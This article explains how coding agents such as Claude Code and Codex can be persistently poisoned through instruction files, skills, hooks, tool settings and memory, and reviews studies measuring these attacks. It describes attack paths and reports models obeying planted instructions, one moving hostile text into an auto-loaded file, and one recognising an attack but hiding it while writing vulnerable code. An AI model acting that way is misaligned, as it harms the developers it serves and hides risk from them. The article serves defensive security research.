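# Persistent poisoning of coding agents through project files, instructions, skills, tools and memory

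## What a coding agent loads, and what lasts between sessions

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do software work. It reads a codebase, edits files, runs tests and other commands, and reports to the person who gave it the task. Among the best known are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Many of these agents run on a developer's own computer, where they can read private source code and often the keys and passwords the developer uses to reach other systems.

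Besides the user's request, a coding agent loads project files, standing instructions, packaged workflows, tool connections and its own notes. Many of these stay in place from one session (one continuous conversation with the agent) to the next. Persistent environment poisoning is a malicious change to something an agent will load again later, so that it can affect work after the attack. The opportunity for such poisoning depends on what the agent loads, when it loads it, who can change it and how long it lasts.

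### The agent loop

The model inside a coding agent takes in text and produces text. The harness, the software around the model, does everything else. It assembles the model's context (all the text the model receives for one step), runs its tools and determines what needs approval.

*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 40 harnesses, describes a five-stage loop. The harness assembles instructions, repository content, the conversation so far and the definitions of the available tools. The model plans an action, such as reading a file or running a command. The harness authorises the request, then executes it or routes it to another program, and the result updates the context for the next round.

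In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) follows a small request through OpenAI's harness. A user asks for an architecture diagram in the project's README. The harness sends a prompt to the model, and the model returns a tool call to read the README. The harness reads the file, appends its contents to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This loop can repeat hundreds of times in a single turn. It stops when the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call.

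Codex keeps no conversation state on the server between these calls, so the harness resends the history with each request. Text can therefore influence the model only while the harness keeps sending it, which is why security depends largely on the rules for what the harness loads.

The order and labelling of the text matter too. Codex gives each item in the prompt a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority), and it gives the contents of the project's instruction files the user role, the same as the user's typed request. Claude Code similarly delivers its equivalent file as a user message immediately after the system prompt. If a stranger adds a line to such a file, the model therefore receives it under the same label as the user's own words. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) bases its threat model on agents trusting the contents of these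 files as if the user had written them, which is reasonable only when nobody else has.

### Three routes into a session

Some settings take effect before the model reads anything, because the harness itself starts tool servers, applies environment settings and runs start-up commands. A model's resistance to manipulation therefore offers no protection at this step. Project trust is the harness setting that determines whether a repository's own instructions, settings and executables are loaded. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) reports tests on Codex and Claude Code in which a repository's settings ran code as soon as the user had trusted the project, before any prompt, model response or command approval.

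The harness automatically adds other material to the context as text at the start of every session, whether or not it is relevant. The model may or may not follow it.

The rest consists of files that the agent chooses to read. In Gadgil and colleagues' test workspace, the harness automatically loads the root instruction file, which contains instructions to consult several other files. Those files enter the context only if the agent follows the instructions. Source code, design notes and documentation mostly enter the context this way, when a task seems to require them.

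### The surfaces, one by one

A surface is a file, setting or store through which an attacker can influence the agent. Zhu and colleagues sort surfaces into six groups by the resource the attacker controls, with instructions and skills in one group and all forms of memory in another. *Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) uses four groups: what executes, what instructs, what connects and what extends. A finer division is useful for studying persistence, since an instruction file and a skill load at different moments and a saved note lasts much longer than a conversation.

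Ordinary project files are the repository's source code, tests, documentation and build scripts. Anyone with permission to commit can change them, and so can the agent. They last as long as the project keeps them, and every clone includes a copy. When the model reads these files, their text serves only as information, but a coding agent also often runs the code in them. For example, an agent asked to fix a failing test will normally start by running the test suite.

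Instruction files are text files, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that the harness loads as guidance at the start of a session. Some papers call them memory files. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex builds a chain of them once per run. It starts with a global file from the user's home folder, then goes from the project root down to the current directory, adding at most one file per directory. Files closer to the current directory come later in the chain and override earlier guidance. By default, Codex stops adding to the chain at 32 KiB.

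According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code loads every CLAUDE.md file in the current directory and the directories above it, and loads those in subdirectories once the agent works with a file there. A CLAUDE.md file can import other files, which can import more, to a depth of four. The first time a project's file imports something from outside the working directory, the harness prompts the user. An edit made during a session takes effect only when the harness next summarises the conversation, when the user reopens the file through the memory menu, or when the next session starts.

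Anthropic describes these files as "context, not enforced configuration" and does not guarantee strict compliance, so a model may not follow a malicious instruction in one either. Only experiments can show how often models do follow such instructions. The loading rules also change between releases. Claude Code has read AGENTS.md directly only since version 2.1.277, and by default it does so only when there is no CLAUDE.md in the project path.

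A skill is a reusable package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a kind of task. OpenAI's *Customization* describes a typical skill as one required file of instructions and metadata, plus optional scripts, reference documents and templates. In Claude Code, the model sees a short description of each skill at the start of a session and, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the full text loads only when the skill is used.

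Skills can come from the organisation's managed settings, the user's personal folder, a plugin or the project itself. Datadog Security Labs' *Malicious Coding Agent Skills and the Risk of Dynamic Context* (2026) stresses project skills, because a cloned repository can bring skills that the developer never installed. It also notes that certain commands inside a Claude Code skill run while the harness prepares the text, before the text reaches the model, so they will already have run even if the model declines the skill.

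In *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), who worked with the toll-road company Transurban, describe how skills get into a firm. Developers find them in public marketplaces, clone them along with open-source projects, or copy them from a colleague's repository. In each case the skill gets the same implicit trust as project source code, but rarely the code review or dependency scanning that an internal library would get. This describes practice at one company, which the researchers take to be typical of the industry.

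MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. An MCP server might let an agent search a company's issue tracker, for example. Each tool comes with a description for the model, supplied by whoever runs the server. Codex includes the tool definitions in its prompt. By default, Claude Code includes only the tool names and the server's general instructions, and fetches a full definition when needed. A server can also change its list of tools during a session, as Bolin notes, so the list may no longer match the one a user inspected on connecting.

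The setting that sets up the connection carries a separate risk. A remote server runs on someone else's machine, but the agent starts a local server as a process on the developer's computer. One entry in a settings file can therefore both add text to the model's context and start a program. Codex's sandbox covers only its own shell tool, and MCP tools have to enforce their own limits. Other settings, such as permissions, environment values and the addresses of outside services, can change what happens without appearing in the context.

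A hook is, in the basic case, a shell command that the harness runs automatically at a set event, though it can also send a web request or query a model. In Anthropic's reference, the events include the start and end of a session, the arrival of a user's prompt, and before and after each tool call. Users, projects, organisations and plugins can all define hooks, and the harness combines them, so a project's hook can run alongside the user's own. GitHub's *Hooks reference* describes similar behaviour for Copilot's command-line tool. In Codex, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, a project's hooks load only after the user has trusted the project's settings, but user-level hooks don't depend on that trust. Anthropic recommends hooks for blocking actions because they run regardless of what the model decides, which also makes a hostile hook serious.

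Short-term memory is the conversation, tool results and summaries held during the current session. The user, the agent and the author of anything the agent opens all contribute to it. The context window, the maximum amount of text the model can handle in one call, limits its size. When a session approaches that limit, the harness compacts the history, replacing it with something shorter. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost during compaction. Codex now replaces the history with a list that includes an encrypted item, so a user cannot simply read what the compaction kept.

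Plan memory consists of the task lists and plans that an agent writes and consults while it works. Codex has a built-in tool for updating its plan. The plan is part of the conversation and is lost when the conversation ends, unless the agent also writes it to a file. An error in the plan can affect more of the agent's later steps than the same error mentioned in passing, because the agent returns to the plan when it picks the next step.

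Long-term memory holds notes, preferences or past experience for later sessions. Claude Code has it on by default in local sessions. The model saves notes on the user's preferences, corrections, current work and useful references. The first 200 lines or 25 KB of the index, whichever comes first, load at the start of every conversation, and more detailed notes load only when the agent opens them. Codex has memory off by default. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, a background process turns conversations that have been idle for a while into memory files. A setting can exclude conversations that used outside material such as web searches or MCP calls.

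Where a note is stored affects who might notice a bad one. A project's CLAUDE.md is normally kept in version control, so a change to it reaches the whole team but also appears in the project's history, where a reviewer can see it. Claude Code's automatic notes stay on one machine, outside the repository, until the user or the agent deletes them. They reach fewer people, but colleagues won't see them in code review.

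The table summarises the normal case; individual products differ.

| Surface | Who can normally change it | When it loads | How long it lasts | Advice or code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary project files | Anyone who can commit; the agent | When the agent opens them | Until someone edits or deletes them | Advice when read; code when the agent, a developer or a setting runs it |
| Instruction files | Project contributors, the user, administrators; the agent if allowed | At session start; some on entry to a subdirectory | Until someone edits or deletes them | Advice |
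| Skills | Skill authors, project contributors, the user, administrators | Description at session start; full text on use | Until someone removes or replaces the package | Advice, plus scripts; some commands run before the model reads the text |
| MCP and other tool settings | The user, administrators, project contributors; the server's operator for tool descriptions | Settings at start-up; tool definitions at start-up or on demand | Until someone removes the setting; the tool list can change at any time | Both: descriptions advise, a local server is a running program |
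| Hooks | The user, administrators, project contributors, plugin authors | At the chosen event | Until someone removes the entry or plugin | Code |
| Short-term memory | The user, the agent, authors of anything the agent reads | Throughout the session | Until compaction drops it or the session ends; resuming restores the conversation | Advice |
| Plan memory | The agent; the user through corrections | When the agent writes or consults it | The session, or longer if the agent saves it | Advice |
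| Long-term memory | The agent or a background process; the user by editing | Part at session start, the rest on demand | Until someone, or the agent, deletes it | Advice |

Entries marked "advice" in the last column can still cause harm, because an agent that accepts bad advice can run a command based on it. But the text takes effect only if the model acts on it, and the action may also need approval.

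### One wrong convention, three sessions

Indirect prompt injection means placing hostile instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page, a bug report or a comment in a source file, rather than in what the user types. It can work because the model receives instructions and information as one stretch of text and cannot reliably tell whose instructions it should follow.

Gadgil and colleagues observe that most research on the problem considers only one session, in which the agent reads the text and the attack succeeds or fails within that task. They compare poisoned memory to stored cross-site scripting, where a website saves hostile code and serves it to whoever loads the page afterwards. In a reflected cross-site scripting attack, by contrast, the code comes back to a visitor in the response to one particular request.

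An innocent mistake can take the same path. Suppose a project records all times in UTC, the international reference time, but an old documentation page still gives local time as the rule.

On Monday a developer asks the agent to add a log entry. The agent opens the old page and writes the entry in local time. It also records in its notes that the project uses local time. Without that note, the mistake would be limited to one line of code.

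On Tuesday a colleague corrects the documentation page. On Wednesday the developer starts a new session and asks for a function that exports data. Monday's conversation is no longer in the context, but the harness loads the note, so the agent writes the export in local time without opening the documentation.

A week later the developer finds the note and deletes it. In a third session the agent has to extend the export function, so it reads the existing code and copies the pattern, which continues the convention without the page or the note.

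Tuesday's correction fixed the page but not the agent's saved note. Wednesday's request had nothing to do with the documentation, so a developer who checked what the agent read in that session would not have found the page. A hostile instruction could persist in the same way, so analysts distinguish between when bad content enters lasting state and when it later has an effect. A model would have no reason to suspect a time-zone rule, but it may recognise a hostile instruction when it first reads it, when it is about to save it, or when it reads it again. The time-zone error could also have been avoided on Wednesday if the agent had saved nothing or had checked its note against the corrected page.

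The example also shows that short-term memory is relevant to persistent poisoning when its contents survive in another form and can affect later work. If the agent had kept no note, Monday's misreading would have affected Wednesday's work only through the code it left behind. A summary can carry content past compaction into the rest of a long session, perhaps without any record of the page it came from. A plan can keep it in context from step to step, and across sessions if the agent saves the plan to disk. A saved note can carry it into a new conversation. Claude Code also stores a transcript of each session, so resuming an old conversation brings back whatever it contained.

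### Attack success rate and persistence rate

The attack success rate is the share of trials, or of checks, in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. The persistence rate is the share of trials in which the planted content is still present at the end of a sequence of sessions. A lower value is better for both rates.

Gadgil and colleagues measure attack success and persistence separately, over several sessions. In a probe session, the agent gets a harmless task that would reveal whether it follows the planted instruction. Next is a stabilisation session, in which the agent works on an unrelated task and might tidy or rewrite its files, and then another probe session. They calculate the attack success rate from the agent's behaviour in the probe sessions, and the persistence rate from the files at the end.

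In an invented example of 20 such sequences, the planted text is still in the file at the end of 12, a persistence rate of 60%. The agent carries out the attacker's aim in 9 of the first probes and 5 of the last ones. The success rate is 5 out of 20, or 25%, for the last probe and 14 out of 40, or 35%, for all probes. If all five successes in the last probe came from sequences in which the text survived, the rate for those sequences is 5 out of 12, or 42%. All these figures are correct, but readers can learn little from a percentage without its denominator.

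Gadgil and colleagues begin with the hostile text already in the file and leave open how it got there. Their success rate is therefore the chance that a planted instruction works, not the chance that an outsider's whole attack succeeds. They also caution against comparing their rates across attackers' aims, because they planted the instructions for each aim in a different file and can't separate the effect of the aim from the effect of the file.

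## How analysts model an attack that lasts

Gadgil and colleagues' experiments start with the hostile text already in the file. An attacker first has to get it there, which can fail in several ways. To study the whole path, analysts divide it into stages, state what the attacker can do (the threat model) and sort possible attacks into types (a taxonomy). They work mostly from documentation, code and earlier reports. This work can show that a path exists, but not how often attacks along it succeed or whether anyone uses it. For example, it can show that nothing in an agent's design stops text on a web page from ending up in its memory.

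### From a web page to a later session

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, divide what they call cross-session stored prompt injection into four stages:

- Injection: hostile content enters the agent through an ordinary channel, such as a document it reads.
- Persistence: something derived from that content stays in the agent's lasting state after the session ends.
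- Incorporation: the normal loading rules bring it into the context of a later session.
- Activation: it changes what the agent says, decides or does, in the direction the attacker wanted.

*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to coding work. A documentation page falsely names an attacker's server as the official download site for a software package. An agent reads the page and saves the claim as an installation note. When a user later asks it to deploy the package, the agent finds the note and recommends the attacker's server, without the attacker having done anything since publishing the page.

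The attack can fail at several points. The agent may save nothing, or its summary may drop the claim. A later search of the memory may rank other notes higher. Even with the note in its context, the model may ignore it or follow a conflicting source. When the attack succeeds, the user may not notice, because the agent can still finish the task. In an example from *MemHarmBench* (2026), the agent writes the expense summary the user asked for but names the wrong recipient.

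Xie and colleagues distinguish unconditional incorporation, where the harness loads the stored material by default, from conditional incorporation, which depends on a search, a file read or a tool call. An instruction file loads automatically, and a contributor's commit can replace the agent's decision to save something, so most of the uncertainty is about whether the model will follow the instructions. An attack through a detailed memory note is uncertain at every stage, while one through a hook doesn't depend on the model's decision.

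The threat models also differ. Xie and colleagues' attacker has no privileged access to the agent but may be one of its users, and their tests begin by giving the agent a hostile request. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) allow the attacker only to plant content in outside material such as web pages, documents and tool outputs. Their attacker can't impersonate the user, and they exclude memory stores that several users share. A success rate measured for an attacker who can talk to the agent would probably be too high for one who can only plant content in outside material.

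### Multiplying the stages

The chance that the whole attack works is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved, given written) × P(acted on, given retrieved)

In an invented example, an attacker makes 100 attempts, and the agent saves the hostile content in 50 of them. A later session retrieves it in 40 of those 50, and the agent acts on it in 24 of those 40. The attack therefore succeeds 24% of the time (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.24).

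The attack's overall success rate can never exceed the lowest of the three rates, but it can be far below the highest. Suppose the agent saves the content 95% of the time, retrieves it in 80% of those cases and acts on it in 10% of those retrievals. The attack succeeds less than 8% of the time, although the 95% rate would look alarming by itself. Similarly, in Xie and colleagues' online-shopping tests, Llama-3.1-8B stored the content in 96.3% of attempts but completed the attack in 28.4%. GLM-5.1 stored it in only 37.0% of attempts but completed the attack in 34.6%.

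Metric names can be misleading. Dash and colleagues use "attack success rate" for the write rate, which is the share of cases in which the hostile instruction reaches memory. Their "retrieval success rate" is the share of those cases in which the agent later behaves as the attacker wanted, so it combines retrieving and acting. For the invented attack with an overall rate of 24%, the first metric would be 50% and the second 48%. A study that planted the instruction in memory directly would also get about 48%, because it skips the write stage.

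Multiplying the rates is valid only if each rate is measured on cases that passed the previous stage. Zang and colleagues point out that each stage works on the output of the previous one, and the memory system may have shortened or reworded the text before storing it. A retrieval rate for the original text may therefore be wrong for the saved version. For the same reason, analysts can't multiply a write rate from one study by an action rate from another that used different models and memory systems.

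The formula also assumes that the agent encounters the hostile content. If only one agent in ten opened the page, the 24% would fall to 2.4% across all agents.

On the other hand, it counts only one later session, and a persistent attack can affect many. In the invented example, each later session has a 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 chance of retrieving the note and acting on it. If three sessions were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.52³, or about 86%, once the note is in memory, and 43% including the write stage. The sessions are unlikely to be independent, since a model that ignored the note once may well ignore it again, and someone may delete the note between sessions. The overall chance would probably fall between 24% and 43%.

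### The comparison with cross-site scripting

Like Gadgil and colleagues, Xie and colleagues compare the problem to stored cross-site scripting (XSS). According to *Types of XSS*, from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a site affected by stored XSS keeps the hostile input, rather than only returning it in its immediate response as in reflected XSS.

Prompt injection within one session resembles reflected cross-site scripting. Poisoning an agent's memory is closer to stored cross-site scripting, where the memory corresponds to the site's database and the later session to the visitor who opens the page. In both stored attacks, the attacker can be long gone when the harm occurs, and a check on the current request can miss the cause.

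The comparison with a malicious script stored in a web page does not hold at the last stage. A browser runs any valid script in the page by fixed rules, but a model may follow a stored instruction, ignore it or warn the user about it, and may respond differently to the same text on different runs. The stored text may also have changed. A script with half its characters missing would usually fail, whereas a summary of a hostile instruction can still work, and Xie and colleagues count it as the same attack if the influence survives.

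This makes the attack less reliable, but it also makes the flaw harder to repair. A website can encode stored input so that the browser displays it as text instead of running it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), by a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why language models have no equivalent fix. In SQL injection, an attacker's input runs as a database command. Databases and browsers process instructions and data differently, so a fix can enforce that separation, but a language model only predicts the next piece of text and has no such separation to enforce. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable and recommends limiting what a misled system can do.

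The comparison fits hooks and start-up commands much better, because the harness runs a stored command by fixed rules, similar to how a browser runs a script.

Xie and colleagues also borrow the idea of taint propagation, in which security tools follow data from an untrusted source through a program until it reaches a sensitive operation. Doing the same for an agent's memory requires knowing where each entry came from. Dash and colleagues find that current systems have no robust way to track this.

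### How content gets into memory

Dash and colleagues focus on the write stage. They describe four write channels, which differ in what triggers the write and what determines its content, and six classes of attack that use these channels.

| Write channel | What starts the write | What determines the content | Attack classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | An instruction to save something | The instruction | Explicit command insertion; conditional command insertion |
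| System prompt | Incoming content that seems to fit a standing rule on what to save | The model's judgement under that rule | Policy-conformant fact injection; false precedent insertion |
| Compaction | A context limit or the end of a session | The compaction prompt and the model's summary | Salience-driven compaction poisoning |
| Experience to procedure | A completed task that looks reusable | The agent's judgement | Skill-procedure insertion |

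In the two command insertion classes, outside content contains an instruction to save something, and the conditional version makes that instruction depend on a later reply from the user. Fact injection presents a falsehood as ordinary information worth keeping, while a false precedent is an invented record of a past success. In compaction poisoning, the hostile content seems important enough for the agent to keep in its summary. Skill-procedure insertion adds a harmful step to a task that the agent then turns into a skill.

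Dash and colleagues trace these attacks to nine structural vulnerabilities. Two are in the model, which can't reliably separate instructions from data or tell which source text came from. Another two are in the prompts, where the rules on what to save are vague and compaction prompts typically don't ask the model to distinguish trusted from untrusted sources.

The other five weaknesses are in the architecture. Once an agent decides to save an entry, typically nothing checks it before it is saved. Content from all sources shares one context. Outside content can influence when the context is compacted. Nothing inspects a newly created skill. An agent that refines its own skills can also build further steps around a harmful one.

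The number nine is a poor measure of how dangerous a given agent is. Dash and colleagues call the missing check on new skills structurally equivalent to the missing check on other memory writes. Two of the nine concern agents that write their own skills, and OpenClaw, one of the two agents they tested, does not write skills through this channel. Content also does not pass through an open channel every time. Their model assumes the agent saves whatever an explicit instruction tells it to, but in their tests OpenClaw did so in only 18% of the explicit-command cases.

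### Where the taxonomies put persistence

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists nineteen threat scenarios in seven categories, grouped into three layers. The layers cover how a malicious skill reaches users and gains their trust, what it can do once active, and how its effects outlast the session or spread to other agents. The persistence category, in the third layer, has two scenarios. In memory file poisoning, a skill writes hostile guidance into instruction files such as AGENTS.md, so the agent behaves differently even in sessions that never use the skill. In configuration injection, the skill changes the agent's settings, for instance to approve dangerous operations in advance. In both cases, the change can remain after the user removes the skill.

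Li and colleagues trace both scenarios to choices made in individual products, not to the skill format, and think both can be mitigated without changing the format. They also label the scenarios that they inferred from the design and that nobody had yet observed. Many taxonomies lack such labels.

Their evidence for persistence is somewhat indirect. For memory files, they cite a security firm's warning and earlier research on poisoned knowledge bases, in which, as Xie and colleagues note, the attacker could modify the store directly. For settings, they cite two flaws in Claude Code where the hostile configuration came from a repository. These flaws are good evidence that a poisoned settings file can do harm, but weaker evidence that skills are what poison it.

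The category is also narrower than its name suggests, since it leaves out two cases in which an agent can load a malicious skill again in later sessions. In the first, a skill that turns malicious after an update keeps the user's approval, which applies to the skill's identity and not to a particular version. Li and colleagues classify this as consent abuse. In the second, copies of a malicious skill survive a marketplace takedown, which they classify as supply chain compromise.

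Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, classify attacks by how they arrive, what form they take and how they spread. They divide the types of spread into single-shot, persistent and self-propagating. Persistent attacks include altered settings, poisoned memory and system backdoors such as scheduled jobs, which can keep running on the computer even if nobody opens the agent again. Removing these backdoors takes ordinary malware cleaning as well as a check of the agent's files.

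### OWASP's entry on memory and context poisoning

In December 2025 OWASP released a list of the ten main risks for agents. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) sums up the sixth, Memory & Context Poisoning (ASI06), as poisoning that changed behaviour long after the initial interaction. Hundreds of people contributed to the list, and it describes its entries as responses to real incidents. It is therefore good evidence of what practitioners worry about, though the numbering doesn't measure how often each risk occurs.

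*ASI06 – Memory & Context Poisoning* (Beck, Habler and colleagues, 2025), an early public draft of the entry, covers cases including false documents in a searchable store, contamination between users who share a context, and instructions that stay dormant until triggered. It also includes "cognitive drift", an unintended divergence between an agent's memory and the real world. The time-zone mistake described earlier would fit this description, though no attack caused it.

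OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, a later post by the entry's co-lead, extends the idea beyond memory files to hooks and local configuration. The co-lead argues that all of these are part of the environment an agent trusts, so they deserve the same scrutiny as credentials. The post draws on a flaw that Cisco researchers found in Claude Code.

MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, has a similar entry called *AI Agent Context Poisoning*. It covers only deliberate manipulation by an adversary, and has one variant for memory and another for the thread (the earlier messages of a conversation). Both organisations' categories therefore include poisoning that may end with the conversation, so anyone who cites either one in an incident report still has to state whether the content reached a new session.

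## Experiments on project files and instruction files

*Bad Memory* (July 2026) tests what agents do when hostile text is already in their files. Gadgil and colleagues built a workspace for a fictional software engineer, with a small library of graph algorithms, notes on programming preferences and a separate area for personal finance. They tested Claude Code with Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 and the stronger Opus 4.7, and Codex with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the stronger GPT-5.5.

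The planted text had one of three goals: credential theft, an unsafe install or advertising. For credential theft, an automatically loaded instruction file told the agent to add code to new Python files that would read and print the user's private key. For the unsafe install, a note on programming preferences told the agent to install a known vulnerable version of a software package. For advertising, a general behaviour file told it to recommend a particular credit card. The user's requests were harmless. The user asked for a new search algorithm in the credential theft and unsafe install tests, and for advice on everyday spending in the advertising test.

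The researchers ran each combination of model and goal ten times. The table shows the share of these single-session trials in which the agent carried out the instructions in the planted text.

| Attacker's goal | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credential theft | 80% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Unsafe install | 100% | 90% | 0% | 80% |
| Advertising | 10% | 0% | 40% | 100% |
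| Mean | 63.3% | 30.0% | 23.3% | 60.0% |

Each mean combines three very different attacks. Opus 4.7's 30% comes entirely from unsafe installs. It carried out nine out of ten and refused everything else. The two stronger models never added the key-reading code, but that doesn't make them safer in general, since GPT-5.5 recommended the credit card in every trial and GPT-5.2 did so in only four.

GPT-5.2's score of zero for the unsafe install is also misleading. The model never ran the command, but it treated the instruction as legitimate. In a later test, it moved the instruction into AGENTS.md, which the harness loads automatically, and told the user to do the installation. The attack counted as a failure even though the planted text had reached a more trusted file.

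Ten trials leave a lot of uncertainty. If the attack fails in all ten, the exact 95% interval for the true success rate runs from 0% to about 31%, because an attack that works 31% of the time would fail ten times in a row in about 2.5% of such experiments. For 8 successes out of 10, the interval runs from 44% to 97%. Gadgil and colleagues' results also varied between runs. When they repeated the same first session as part of a longer test, Haiku 4.5's credential theft rate was 60% instead of 80%, and Opus 4.7's unsafe install rate was 70% instead of 90%.

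The goals are also hard to compare, because each was tested in its own file. The advertising rule contradicted an existing workspace rule against favouring brands, and Opus 4.7 cited that contradiction when it flagged the text. Claude Code's low rates for advertising might come from the goal, the file or the conflicting rule. Testing every goal in every file would help separate these explanations.

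### The same attack over several sessions

The researchers then ran their sequence of probe, stabilisation and probe sessions, again ten times per combination. Each pair of figures in the table gives the success rates in the first and last sessions, and the column beside it gives the persistence rate.

| Model | Credential theft | Text remains | Unsafe install | Text remains | Advertising | Text remains |
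|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 60%, 100% | 100% | 80%, 10% | 100% | 10%, 0% | 60% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0%, 0% | 100% | 70%, 90% | 100% | 0%, 0% | 90% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30%, 0% | 0% | 0%, 0% | 100% | 40%, 20% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0%, 0% | 20% | 80%, 10% | 100% | 100%, 90% | 100% |

Across the three goals, the average success rate was 43.3% for Haiku 4.5, 26.7% for Opus 4.7, 15.0% for GPT-5.2 and 46.7% for GPT-5.5. The average persistence rate was 86.7% for Haiku 4.5, 96.7% for Opus 4.7, 50.0% for GPT-5.2 and 73.3% for GPT-5.5. The text therefore survived more often with the Claude models, although one sentence in the paper states the reverse.

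The rate at which Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 ran the unsafe install fell from 80% to 10% in the last session because the attack had already worked and the package was on the machine, not because the models had become more careful.

Gadgil and colleagues explain Haiku 4.5's rise from 60% to 100% on credential theft in a similar way. They say that by the last session, a file from the first one already contained the key-reading code, so the model was less suspicious of it. But the rise comes entirely from the four sequences in which the first session did not carry out the attack, so those sequences should have had no such code to copy. The rise may partly be noise, since four changes would all go the same way one time in eight if changes in either direction were equally likely.

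### Why Opus 4.7 refused the text but left it in place

Opus 4.7 left the planted text in place in 29 of 30 repeated-attack sequences (96.7%). In the install sequences, it mostly obeyed the text and so did not remove it. In the other sequences, it refused every time but tended not to edit the file. In one advertising trial, it identified the rule as a likely injection, ignored it, recommended deleting it and asked the user whether to do so, but the rule stayed in place for the next session.

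Asking first is often sensible, because an agent that deletes whatever looks suspicious will sometimes delete a legitimate rule. In this workspace, however, the standing instructions made the agent responsible for maintaining these files. Leaving the text in place also exposes any later session that uses a weaker model. Gadgil and colleagues give the example of a user who switches to a cheaper model when close to a usage limit. Switching from Opus 4.7 to Haiku 4.5 would replace a model that never added the key-reading code with one that usually did.

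The two GPT models more often removed the credential text. In the examples given, they replaced it with a security rule of their own. Haiku 4.5 deleted the advertising rule in four of ten sequences. The researchers warn that a model's stated reason for an edit or a refusal may not be the real cause.

Gadgil and colleagues also ran sequences in which the first and last sessions tested different attacks. Opus 4.7 carried out the unsafe install in 70% of last sessions when the advertising test came first, but in none when the credential test came first. They suggest that the credential attack made the model more suspicious. A new session doesn't include the previous conversation, so any suspicion would have to come from the workspace or saved notes. The credential text was still in the instruction file, and it may have drawn attention to the less obvious instruction.

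All these results leave out the write stage. Gadgil and colleagues found it hard to make an agent write hostile outside content into its own instruction files. But *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (Huang, Zhang and Jia, 2026) reports that malicious rules entered persistent memory in 61.7% to 77.5% of trials on Claude Code and OpenClaw. An attacker may not need the agent to write the hostile content, since users copy instruction files from public repositories and malicious skills have altered agents' files in real attacks.

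### Instruction files that discourage safety checks

*Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller, 2026) tested whether a malicious instruction file can make an agent write code that works but is vulnerable. The Ruhr University Bochum team published its first results in October 2026. The experiment used 36 tasks from SecRepoBench, a benchmark in which an agent fills in a missing piece of a real C or C++ project.

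The tasks cover 12 classes of weakness, such as reading past the end of an array. For each class, the researchers wrote two instruction files that presented leaving out defensive checks as good engineering, one recommending the practice and the other insisting on it. They ran each task once without a file and once with each version, on three configurations: Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5, OpenCode (an open-source agent) with Qwen 3.8 27B, and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A completion counted as secure if it compiled and an input known to crash the faulty code no longer set off an error detector.

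The share of secure completions changed by −8 to +6 percentage points, with no consistent pattern across agents or versions of the file. In four of the six comparisons, the share was slightly higher with the malicious file than without it.

The agents differed more in what they told the developer. Claude Code named the file in about two thirds of its final messages. In one, it explained that it had left out checks because of the file's instructions, and warned that a malformed input could still cause a crash. The code was insecure, but a developer who read the message would have known why. OpenCode rarely mentioned the file in its final messages, though it often did in its reasoning, which developers may never read.

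Recognising the attack didn't reliably prevent it either. In 18 sessions, all on OpenCode, the model called the file an attack in its reasoning, but it named the file in its final message in only four of them. The code was less secure than in the run without a file in three of the 18 sessions, and more secure in two. In one of the three, DeepSeek's model decided to disregard the file and still produced vulnerable code.

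These results don't contradict *Bad Memory*. Gadgil and colleagues planted specific instructions and looked for specific actions, such as installing a package. The Bochum files gave general advice on coding style, and the outcome depended on whether one particular bug remained. The two studies also used different models.

### Why one run per task settles so little

A model may write secure code on one run of a task and insecure code on the next. Suppose it writes secure code 70% of the time, whether or not the malicious file is present. A run with the file and a run without it will differ 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), and in half of those cases the file will seem to have caused the insecure code.

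Santos de Moura and colleagues compared 204 pairs of runs, one with a file and one without. In 30 pairs, only one of the two runs was secure. It was the run with the file in 15 of those pairs and the run without it in the other 15. Chance alone would produce this pattern, so the study doesn't establish that the files had an effect.

The results also don't establish that the malicious files had no effect. Each of the six comparisons had at most 36 pairs, and the two outcomes differed in about five pairs on average. Even if all five had the worse outcome with the malicious file, chance would produce a result that one-sided about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold. Statistical significance would require six such pairs, a change of about 17 percentage points, so a file that made one completion in ten insecure could easily go undetected.

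Pooling the 204 pairs narrows the uncertainty somewhat. If the pairs were independent, the counts would be compatible with an average change of about 5 or 6 points in either direction. The real uncertainty is larger because each run without a file appears in two pairs. The pooled figure could also hide a harmful effect on one agent and none on another.

Repeated runs would show how often each task produces a secure result in each condition. The Bochum team plans to run each task at least three times per condition and to add a harmless instruction file as another control.

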